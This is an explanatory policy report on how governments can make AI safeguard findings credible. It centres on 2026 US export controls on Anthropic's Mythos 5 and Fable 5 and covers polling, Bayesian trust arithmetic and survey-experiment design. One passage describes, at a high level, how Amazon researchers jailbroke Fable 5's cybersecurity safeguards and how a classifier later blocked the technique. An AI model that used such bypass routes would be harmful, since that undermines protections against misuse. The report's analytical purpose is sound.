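# How a government can make its AI safety findings credible to a distrustful public

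## What a government finding of adequate AI safeguards is

A government finding of adequate AI safeguards is a government body's official decision that the safeguards on an AI model are good enough for a particular release to go ahead. The body can also find them inadequate. Safeguards are the technical and organizational measures developers take to prevent people from misusing a model and the model from causing harm, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering conversations as they happen, and restricting who may have an account. The findings discussed here concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Very few people outside the developer and the government can test the safeguards on these models, so nearly everyone else has to decide whether to trust the finding.

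The United States began issuing findings of this kind in June 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on two models made by Anthropic, which then withdrew both from the market, and 18 days later he lifted the controls. He did this in three letters that contain almost no reasons.

### June and July 2026

The trouble began in April 2026, when Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, unveiled Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and write the code to exploit them. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release. It first gave the model to 12 American technology and financial firms, in a program named Glasswing, so that they could patch their systems before attackers caught up. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how access expanded to about 40 more firms and then to a list of 111 organizations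 that the administration approved. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China.

On June 2 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave officials 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would designate models above a certain threshold of hacking ability "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model crossed the threshold, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to anyone else, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early. In practice, the trusted partners of 2026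 were organizations that the government approved for early or restricted access. Trump did not define "covered frontier model", as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

In Section 3(c) of the order, Trump wrote that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. In Section 5 he added that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. Companies therefore had no obligations under the order, and those that cooperated got no procedural protection in return.

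Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on June 9. Fable 5, for the general public, had heavy cybersecurity safeguards, while Mythos 5, for a small number of Glasswing partners, had fewer. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

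According to a source at Anthropic, the government telephoned the company at about 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic left them up. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required a license to export or transfer either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever located. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so the requirement also covered foreign users in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality in real time, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

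Two weeks of talks followed. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

In a second letter on June 26, Lutnick wrote "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). An annex named the partners, more than 100 American institutions that included large companies and government agencies. The controls on Fable 5 remained. A third letter on June 30 withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

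OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, meanwhile went through something similar without any published order. On June 26 it announced its GPT-5.6 models but released them only to about 20 companies. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that the government had asked for this, and that such a process should not "become the long-term default". The request came from the White House staff who handle cybersecurity and science policy, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). In public, OpenAI used softer wording, saying it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government.

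On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a general launch. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, had run additional tests, and OpenAI had kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the models on July 9. A White House official rejected that account in a statement added to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." A week earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had written on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

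### What Lutnick wrote and what he left out

| Letter | Decision | Stated grounds | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12, to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | License required for any export or transfer of Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person | Two legal provisions; an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | In force "until further notice"; criminal and civil penalties for breach |
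| June 26, to its chief compute officer, Tom Brown | No license for Mythos 5 where the user is an entity in Annex A, one of its foreign employees, or one of Anthropic's | A review of "diversion risks"; "significant progress"; appropriate safeguards | Lutnick may reconsider if circumstances change, and may change the list "at any time"; Anthropic will work with the government on protocols and standards |
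| June 30, to Brown | All controls on both models withdrawn | A new evaluation of diversion risks; steps that Anthropic had taken | Commerce may reimpose the license requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments |

Diversion is an export-control term for goods ending up with someone other than the approved user. Anthropic's commitments in the last letter were to proactively detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026).

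Reporters who had seen Lutnick's June 12 letter to Anthropic disagreed about whether he had given a basis for the restrictions. Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that he acted because officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg reported in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* that he "gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary", though he had cited export laws on civilian technology with intelligence uses.

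The Reuters and Bloomberg reports are consistent under the regulation Lutnick relied on, Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the section lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries. Reuters reported Lutnick's assertion of that risk. Bloomberg was looking for the facts behind it, and Lutnick supplied none. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. He also did not explain why a provision aimed at a handful of countries justified shutting out Canadians and Germans.

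Anyone drafting a finding can make the mistake of repeating the legal test in the regulation's own words instead of giving a reason. The repetition looks like a reason, and careful journalists will report it as one, but nobody outside the government can check it.

The omissions go beyond the first letter. The questions House members asked on June 18, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), are a usable list of what a reader would want to know. They asked for the factual basis of the risk, the technical evaluations behind it, and the names of the agencies, contractors or outside evaluators who prepared them. They asked whether other models had the same capability and whether Commerce had judged all of them by one standard. They also asked what criteria would lead Lutnick to lift the controls and who would decide. The members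 wanted answers by June 26, the day Lutnick issued his finding that safeguards were adequate. Published accounts of his letter contain no criteria, test results or evaluators' names. Bloomberg's reporters Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, could not establish what steps had satisfied the government.

Lutnick also did not explain why these roughly 100 institutions were trustworthy and others were not, and critics called the choice unfair and opaque. The June 30 letter ended the dispute but left these questions unanswered. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the letter gave no criteria for reimposing the controls, did not promise notice, a hearing or an appeal, and set no standard for other developers.

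The legal instrument partly explains this. Commerce used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a license. The department can send one without the public notice and comment that a new rule would involve. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026). Lutnick wrote the June 12 letter to a company that already knew a good deal about the dispute, and the public read it because Bloomberg published it four days later. This private notice became the only official account of whether a product used by hundreds of millions of people was safe to have on the market.

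### Two accounts of why it happened

With so little in the letters, the reasons reached the public through unnamed officials, posts on X and company blogs.

The administration gave two reasons, the jailbreak and Anthropic's attitude. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed Fable's safeguards, and that the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," he wrote, in a post that the Miami Herald quotes. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said that "this would have never happened" if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. Another official complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic "came to every fork in the road and took the wrong fork".

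Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the evidence the company had received was verbal and that the jailbreak was narrow, amounting to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. The technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company said that testers, including the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Sources close to the company said the government had approved the release in advance and that Anthropic had never refused to resolve the issue.

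Both sides accept that Amazon's researchers got around a safeguard, that before the letter went out the government asked Anthropic to take the models down, and that the models stayed up until the letter arrived. They disagree about how serious the bypass was, which is a factual question. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, down to its small Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of exploit code in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. But Anthropic gave her the report and ran the model comparison itself. The government could have responded with its own tests. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and that CAISI was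 responsible for the evaluation, but the department did not publish it.

The official reasons also kept changing. On the first night, an administration official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems against it (*Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). No improvement to Fable's safeguards could have met that condition. Three days later, a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the answer might be an "attitude fix". The published passages of the letter that ended the controls mention neither reason. A reader can't tell from these accounts whether the finding reflects a better filter, a better-prepared government or a more deferential company.

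### The terms

From here on, *finding* means a government body's official decision that an AI model's safeguards are or are not adequate. Lutnick's letter of June 26 is a plain example. The letter of June 12 amounts to a negative finding in the language of export law. The July clearance of GPT-5.6 is a doubtful case because one unnamed source said it existed and one unnamed official said there was nothing to clear. If officials test a model, negotiate changes to its release and then deny having decided anything, the public has no finding to believe or reject.

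A finding that safeguards are adequate applies only to particular users and risks. Lutnick found the safeguards on Mythos 5 sufficient for about a hundred named American institutions, against one risk, diversion. He did not find that the model was safe. A complete finding would specify the model and version, the permitted users, the risk, the standard, the evidence, the evaluators and the circumstances that would reopen it. Lutnick specified the model and the users and, loosely, the risk and the circumstances for reopening, but not the standard, the evidence or the evaluators.

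*Credibility* is how far people believe a finding, whether or not it is correct. *Legitimacy* is the belief that a body has the right to decide and that people ought to obey it. Someone can be convinced that Fable 5 was dangerous and still think that Commerce had no power over it. The legal debate in June was roughly about that power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic said that a government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this was not such a process.

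*Compliance* means doing what a rule or decision requires. *Acceptance* is willingness to go along with a decision, even one that a person dislikes. Anthropic complied with the June 12 order within five hours and published its disagreement the same night. OpenAI went along with a request that had no legal force and immediately announced that it did not want the practice to last. An official who looks only at compliance would consider both cases successes. Kessler nearly did this at the July hearing, when he said that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed off the voluntary path. Fear of another letter can keep companies compliant for a long time, but an official can't tell from their compliance whether they will volunteer bad news about their own models, as a testing program needs them to do.

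*Procedural justice* is the perceived fairness of how officials reach a decision. Researchers contrast it with *outcome favorability*, which is whether a person likes the result. A losing party usually complains about both, as Anthropic did on June 12 when it objected to losing its product and to the way it lost it. A winner's complaints are better evidence of concern about procedure. On June 30 Anthropic had what it wanted, but it still called for rules "applied equally across frontier model developers" and for a durable, transparent process. Companies write their statements for effect, so this proves little about what Anthropic's managers felt, but it is what one would expect if they cared about procedure as well as the outcome.

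The last two terms describe kinds of distrust. *Cynicism* means expecting officials to act from self-interest or loyalty, and doubt about competence means expecting them to mean well but get things wrong. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026) reports that Jimmy Goodrich, a University of California researcher who was puzzled that the order hit allies as well as adversaries, told Reuters it "was not well thought-out". His criticism expresses doubt about competence, while others took the cynical view that the order was one more move in the administration's feud with Anthropic.

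What might help depends on whether people distrust the government's competence or its motives. Someone who doubts that Commerce can evaluate a hacking tool may be reassured to learn that skilled testers spent two weeks attacking it. A cynic can accept that and still reply that the testers found what their superiors wanted. Some official statements increase one kind of distrust without affecting the other. When Axios asked the secretary in September whether he trusted Amodei, he said, "They've done what we asked" (*Lutnick: Anthropic is "back on the right side"*, 2026). That answer wouldn't make anyone doubt his competence, but a cynic would take it to mean that the company was being forgiven.

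### Being believed and deserving belief

Credibility, as defined above, depends on the audience, which can misjudge a finding. People may believe a careless finding because a confident official announced it, and then use a model that can hurt them. They may also dismiss a sound finding because they dislike the government that made it, and then ignore a warning or do without a useful tool. An official who only wants to be believed will be satisfied when people believe a careless finding.

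So a finding needs a second property, and a workable test for it is whether the decision would probably have been different if the safeguards had been different. If officials would have written the same letter about weak safeguards, the letter is not evidence that the safeguards are strong, even if they are.

The June 30 finding is hard to judge by this test. According to Anthropic, the company trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding work. That is a real change, and it came before the controls were lifted. Anthropic also wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested "both our prior and new safeguards" and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place on June 12,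 when Lutnick acted against them. Perhaps the testers had not finished by then, or perhaps they rated the safeguards as a whole while Lutnick was worried about one weakness. Either explanation would be reasonable, but the government gave neither, and the public learned the testers' verdict only from Anthropic, whose product they were testing.

The finding may therefore have deserved belief, but outsiders had no good grounds for believing it. Secrecy often causes this problem, and the administration added to it in August when it finished the framework Trump had ordered but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Winning belief for a finding that doesn't deserve it is easier and does more harm. An official seal, a fluent spokesman or a list of well-known partners can raise confidence in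 any finding, good or bad.

Measures to make a government's findings credible should lead people to believe those findings about as much as the work behind them warrants. Some measures, such as a reassuring press release, are about as easy to take whether or not the finding is sound, so they can raise belief without giving anyone a reason for it. Others, such as releasing test results that outside experts can try to reproduce, are much riskier when the finding is bad, because somebody is likely to notice. Measures of the second kind will sometimes reduce a government's credibility, which is what they are supposed to do when a finding is bad.

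### Who has to be convinced

A finding has at least three audiences, and the June letters served them unequally.

The companies came closest to being the intended readers, but only Anthropic got the letters. It also had daily meetings with officials and could ask what they wanted. OpenAI and the other developers had to infer the standard from what happened to a competitor. Companies that had built products on Fable 5 were even worse off. The government gave them no notice and did not ask for their comments, and one of them, Legion LegalTech, went to court. Developers mainly need criteria that let them predict the next decision. They can also test their own models, so a vague technical claim is unlikely to convince them.

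Most of the public will never read a test report, so they can judge only whether officials seem honest, whether the reasons given are consistent, and whether people with no stake in the outcome agree. They had little evidence of any of these over the summer. Officials gave several reasons, and a week after Lutnick had announced an approval, the White House denied that approvals existed. As Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* put it, almost everything on the record was "secondhand", much of it from parties with a stake in the outcome.

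Allied governments have reason to examine American findings closely, since their citizens and companies use the models but have no say in the decisions. The June 12 order treated British and Russian engineers alike, and the June 26 exemption went to American institutions. Semafor reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. Christakis (2026), a law professor at Grenoble, urged Europeans in *The Anthropic episode* not to read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. He thought it might reflect a legitimate security concern or a misguided response, but could not say which. Allies can sometimes see classified evidence, so the American government could have settled that question for them privately. But allies also have to consider whether Washington would use the same power against a friendly country in a trade dispute,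 and they can't learn that from tests of a model's safeguards.

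## Measuring public distrust before a finding is issued

An agency that wants the public to believe its findings should measure public trust before it has anything to announce. Someone who has just lost a product, or watched a company they dislike get its way, will judge the officials partly by the result, so a survey taken soon after a finding measures disappointment as well as distrust.

A poll happened to provide a partial baseline of public distrust just before the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic arrived on June 12, 2026. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors safety rules for AI, polled 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11. According to its *AI Toplines* (2026), 65% supported a formal safety review for advanced models, and 57% disapproved of the president, who would be in charge of the review. The institute did not ask whether voters would believe the government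 if it declared a particular model safe or dangerous.

### What pollsters asked in 2026

Polls throughout the year found that large majorities of Americans wanted more AI regulation. Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19, while Anthropic's models were off the market. Its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 89% supported requiring companies to submit their most powerful systems to independent reviewers before deployment. The same share wanted companies to publish their safety test results, and 81% supported a federal power to block a risky system. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), also by Verasight, gives the last figure as 80% because of rounding.

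Respondents had to support or oppose each of these proposals, with no option for "not sure" and no mention of drawbacks, which inflates the totals. The AI Policy Institute instead told people that critics feared red tape, slower innovation and too much official control, and let them say they were unsure. Even so, 65% supported formal review and 19% opposed it.

Public demand for AI regulation had not faded by October. In a survey of 2,980 Americans, 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, 2026). Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found in a survey of October 1 to 5 that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

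The parties differ less on these questions than on almost anything else in American politics.

| Poll | What respondents said | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June 18–19, 1,690 adults | Require independent review before deployment | 89% | 91% | 87% |
| Verasight, same poll | Let the federal government block a system "found to pose a risk" | 81% | 83% | 80% |
| Verasight, same poll | Government should have the final say in safety disputes | 49% | 53% | 52% |
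| AI Policy Institute, June 10–11, 1,007 likely voters | Prefer required government review to voluntary review | 65% | 70% | 62% |
| Navigator Research, October 1–5 | Want more regulation of AI | 66% | 74% | 61% |
| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, October, 2,980 adults | Government does too little to regulate AI | 76% | 86% | 68% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 10–11, 1,007 likely voters | Disapprove of the president's performance | 57% | 94% | 17% |

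The largest party gap on regulation is 18 points. On the president's performance it is 77.

Navigator asked respondents to pick the three bodies they would trust most to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration with 33%. AI companies and an international organization got 21% each, and 17% trusted nobody on the list. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes an earlier Gallup survey in which 72% said that independent experts should test AI systems before release, while 48% said the government should and 37% said each company should.

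Navigator's figures are rankings, so someone who names independent experts as one of three choices may trust them only a little more than the rest. The question format matters a great deal. *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll from around the same time, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, more than twice the share that picked a new agency from Navigator's list. The phrase "independent experts" also won't sound neutral to everyone. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

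Confidence in the people now in charge is much lower than support for regulation. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in early October, 57% of registered voters said the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress (International Business Times, *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules*, 2026). A third of Republicans shared this view of the administration (the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待*, 2026). In November, 56% of registered voters disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 26% approved (EconoTimes, *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

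Many Americans trust neither party on AI, so a change of party in the White House would not by itself fix the distrust. In an Associated Press-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, two thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but about four in ten trusted neither party on the issue (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Only about half of the people in each party thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI. In Navigator's October survey, 44% trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 20% on immigration (*Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling*, 2026).

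In a figure from October, Agsten and Bruine de Bruin report that 59% of Americans distrust the national government to act in society's best interest in the development of data centers, which use a lot of electricity and cause disputes over power bills and land. A person can distrust Washington on where to put data centers and still believe its tests of a hacking tool, or the other way round. Officials should therefore not quote the 59% as the share of the public that would reject an AI safety finding.

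### Backing a power to block is not believing a finding

Verasight asked whether the federal government should be able to block an AI system "if it is found to pose a risk". Because the question takes the finding for granted, the 81% who said yes can include people who want the government to stop dangerous models but expect this government to call a model dangerous because it dislikes the company.

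In the AI Policy Institute's polling, 94% of Democrats disapproved of Trump's performance, yet 70% wanted companies to have to submit their models to his government for review. Perhaps they were thinking of the federal government as an institution that will outlast him. Their answers don't show how they would view a finding signed by his commerce secretary.

Verasight came closest to asking about this with the question "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?", which offered Anthropic and the US government as the choices. The government got 30% and Anthropic 14%, while 56% said they did not know enough about the situation. More of the same respondents, 49%, said the government should generally have the final say when it disagrees with an AI company, while 15% said companies should. In the terms defined earlier, the 49% measures legitimacy. The 30% is nearer to credibility,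 but it compares two parties to a dispute, and someone can trust the government more than the company while believing neither. Republicans leaned furthest toward the government, by 38% to 9%, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

In February 2026, months before the export controls, the government and Anthropic were in a dispute over limits on military uses of Anthropic's models. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, commissioned a poll of 1,976 adults on February 25. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 47% called penalizing Anthropic government overreach and 29% called it necessary for national security. Among those who had heard of the dispute, 57% of Democrats saw overreach, against 39% of Republicans. The parties therefore agreed less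 about penalizing a specific company than about the government's general powers. But the dispute was about military access, and the poll did not measure whether people would have believed a technical finding.

No pollster appears to have asked the public whether it believed the Commerce Department's findings of June 2026. The AI Policy Institute ran another poll on June 18, six days after the first letter, surveying 1,023 likely voters, but its *Export Control Toplines* (2026) cover three bills on chips and some general priorities.

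Election polling offers a usable model. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) includes a question on how much people trust government certifications of election results. A certification is an official finding on a factual matter that few citizens can check for themselves, made by people who may have a stake in it. In the poll, 34% trusted certifications a great deal or quite a bit, 33% a moderate amount, and 32% a little or not at all. An agency could ask almost the same question about its findings on AI safeguards.

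### How much a finding should change a reasonable person's mind

A distrustful public may be reasoning soundly from what it expects of officials. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a way to calculate how much difference the distrust makes. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates of anyone's actual beliefs.

Suppose an observer thinks a model has a 70% chance of being safe but doesn't know whether the official in charge is honest or partial. An honest official clears every safe model and, because tests miss things, also clears 10% of unsafe ones. A partial official clears friends and blocks rivals, whether or not their models are safe. The observer knows whether the company is a friend or a rival.

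In a hypothetical 1,000 such cases, 700 models are safe and 300 are unsafe, the company is the official's friend, and the observer is 90% sure that the official is honest. An official of either kind, honest or partial, would clear all 700 safe models. An honest official would also clear 10% of the unsafe models, or 30, while a partial one would clear all 300. Weighted by the observer's 90% and 10% probabilities, these come to 27 and 30, so the observer should expect 757 clearances, 700 of them for safe models. An observer who hears of a clearance should therefore be about 92% confident that the model is safe.

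If the company is a rival, the honest official blocks none of the safe models and 90% of the unsafe ones, while the partial official blocks everything. That gives 70 blocked safe models and 273 blocked unsafe ones. After a block, the observer's confidence that the model is safe should therefore fall from 70% to about 20% (70 out of 343).

The same arithmetic for an observer who is only 20% sure of the official's honesty gives very different results.

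| Observer's confidence that the official is honest | Belief that the model is safe, before any finding | After the official clears a friend | After the official blocks a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 92% | 20% |
| 20% | 70% | 74% | 66% |

Both observers start with the same evidence and the same opinion of the model. After a block, the cynical observer hardly changes their opinion and goes on using the model, while the other thinks it is probably dangerous. In this example, distrust weakens warnings more than clearances, because a clearance only confirms what both observers were already inclined to think.

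Better testing would also do little to persuade the cynic. If the honest official's tests caught every unsafe model, a clearance would raise the trusting observer's confidence that the model is safe to 96% instead of 92%. It would raise the cynic's to 74.5% instead of 74.0%, because the cynic doubts whether the tests affect the official's decision.

Findings also change what people think of the official. A biased official would certainly block a rival, and an honest one probably would not. So when the official blocks a rival, the trusting observer's confidence in the official's honesty should drop from 90% to about 71%, and the cynic's from 20% to about 6%. A government that keeps issuing findings that suit it will lose credibility even if each one is correct.

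A finding against the official's inclination has the opposite effect. Under these assumptions a partial official never clears a rival, so a clearance for a rival takes both observers to about 96%. The June 30 letter looks like such a case, because Commerce cleared a company that many people thought the administration disliked. But the reasoning holds only if the audience still regards the company as a rival. A cynic could argue that Anthropic had settled its differences with the administration by then, and Lutnick's remark in September that the company had done what officials asked makes that argument easier.

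### What to ask beforehand

The example depends on four beliefs that an agency can ask people about directly: how likely a model of this kind is to be safe, how good the government's tests are, whether officials will follow the test results, and which companies officials favor. None of the 2026 polls covers all four. For a cynic, the belief about whether officials will follow the results matters most.

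Verasight asked the public whether the AI industry's proposals for regulation were designed mainly to protect the public or mainly to benefit the companies. 9% said the public, 43% said the companies, 15% said both equally, and 33% were unsure. An agency could adapt this question to ask whether its own decisions about AI models serve mainly to protect the public or mainly to help companies that officials like. A separate question should ask whether its staff can tell a safe model from an unsafe one, because a single question about "trust" would not distinguish people who doubt the agency's motives from people who doubt its competence.

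Letting some people answer in their own words also helps. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that anyone in Washington is "weak on doing anything for anyone but themselves right now". She is expressing cynicism, in the sense used here, about both parties, which a question about approval of the president would have missed.

The questionnaire should offer "I don't know enough to say", because more than half the public chose a similar answer in the June poll, and those people are still open to persuasion. An outside pollster should conduct the survey and publish the full wording, since people who distrust the government may decline a government survey or be guarded in answering it. The pollster should survey the same people again after the finding so that the agency can see who changed their minds, which two separate samples would not show. Interviews will work better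 for developers and allied governments, which are too few to poll, and companies that fear receiving the next letter should be promised confidentiality.

### Testing a remedy by survey experiment

A baseline survey can show that people suspect favoritism, but not whether outside reviewers or published test results would reduce the suspicion. Asking people directly doesn't reveal this reliably, because almost everybody approves of independent review in the abstract. A survey experiment avoids the problem by showing randomly chosen groups different descriptions and then asking all of them the same question. If the groups are large enough, they will be similar in other respects, so a difference in their answers comes from the descriptions. Published experiments on transparency and agency design use the same method.

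Verasight ran a small survey experiment in June on an unrelated proposal, a bill to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. It told 841 people that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed the bill and told 849 others only that "a Senator" had. Support was 64% with his name and 69% without it. Among Republicans, it was 48% with the name and 59% without. The overall 5-point difference is barely distinguishable from chance in groups of that size, and is not distinguishable after allowing for Verasight's weighting. Still, the experiment suggests that a test of findings could vary whether the announcement carries the name of a politician, the name of the testing unit, or neither.

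To test a remedy such as outside review, the agency might write a one-page announcement that a fictional model's safeguards are adequate. Half the participants read only that page. The other half read the same page with two more sentences, explaining that reviewers whom the secretary could not appoint or dismiss had examined the tests. Everyone then says how likely it is that the safeguards are adequate. The extra sentences must describe something the agency can actually do, because a result for an idealized panel of reviewers doesn't help an official who can only offer a committee of contractors.

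This design can't show whether the description of the reviewers helps people judge the finding or merely reassures them, as a gold seal on the letterhead might. The agency therefore also needs to include a flawed finding that participants shouldn't believe. For example, the page could state that officials tested an earlier version of the model, not the one going on sale. Participants would then be split into four groups, reading either the sound or the flawed finding, with or without the description of the reviewers. If the description raises belief in the sound finding but not in the flawed one, it helps people judge. If it raises belief in both equally, people are reacting to the reassurance and not examining the work. A pilot should check that readers notice the flaw. If they don't, the agency has to rewrite the page before it can learn anything from the experiment.

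The agency should also decide in advance how small an effect it wants to be able to detect. Say that 40% of people believe the plain announcement and that a rise to 45% would be worth the cost of the reviewers. The usual standards are a 5% significance level, which means that a useless remedy will appear to have an effect one time in 20, and 80% power, which means that the study will detect a real 5-point rise four times in five. The number of people in each group is then

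(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,530.

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The second bracket measures how much individual answers vary, and the last term is the square of the difference to detect. Because of that square, detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take only about 385 people per group.

Most national polls are too small to detect a 5-point effect. Detecting one takes two groups of 1,530, or 3,060 people, which is more than any 2026 poll described above that has a published sample size. Four groups, or about 6,100 people, are enough to test whether the remedy works for the sound finding and, separately, for the flawed one. Showing that it works 5 points better for the sound finding than for the flawed one takes about twice as many people, roughly 12,200, because that comparison combines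 the random error of all four groups.

Weighting increases the required sample size further, because counting some respondents more heavily to make the sample resemble the population makes the results less precise. The margins of error that Verasight and AP-NORC published imply that they would need about 1.4 and 1.9 times as many people as a simple random sample for the same precision. That would raise 1,530 people per group to roughly 2,100 to 2,900.

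The people who most need convincing are a minority of any general sample. If a third of the public distrusts the agency, an experiment would need roughly 4,600 people per group to detect a 5-point change among the distrustful alone. The agency can spend less by using the baseline survey to identify these people and inviting mostly them to the experiment. It should write down the main question, the group it cares about and the sample size before any data come in. Otherwise, the press office could search through enough subgroups to find one in which the reviewers seemed to increase trust, even if that result was due to chance.

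## Designing a fair procedure, and how far fairness wins acceptance

Once an agency knows what people suspect, it can change how it reaches its findings to give them less to suspect. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied what makes a procedure seem fair. Tom Tyler argues that fair treatment leads people to see an authority as legitimate and therefore to obey it. If he is right, an agency could win acceptance even from people who lose out from its findings. His theory and its predecessors are a good guide to designing a procedure, but experiments give much weaker support to the claim that fairness wins acceptance. Much of the research also concerns police officers, who deal with people face to face, whereas most of the public will only read about an AI finding.

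### How the theory works

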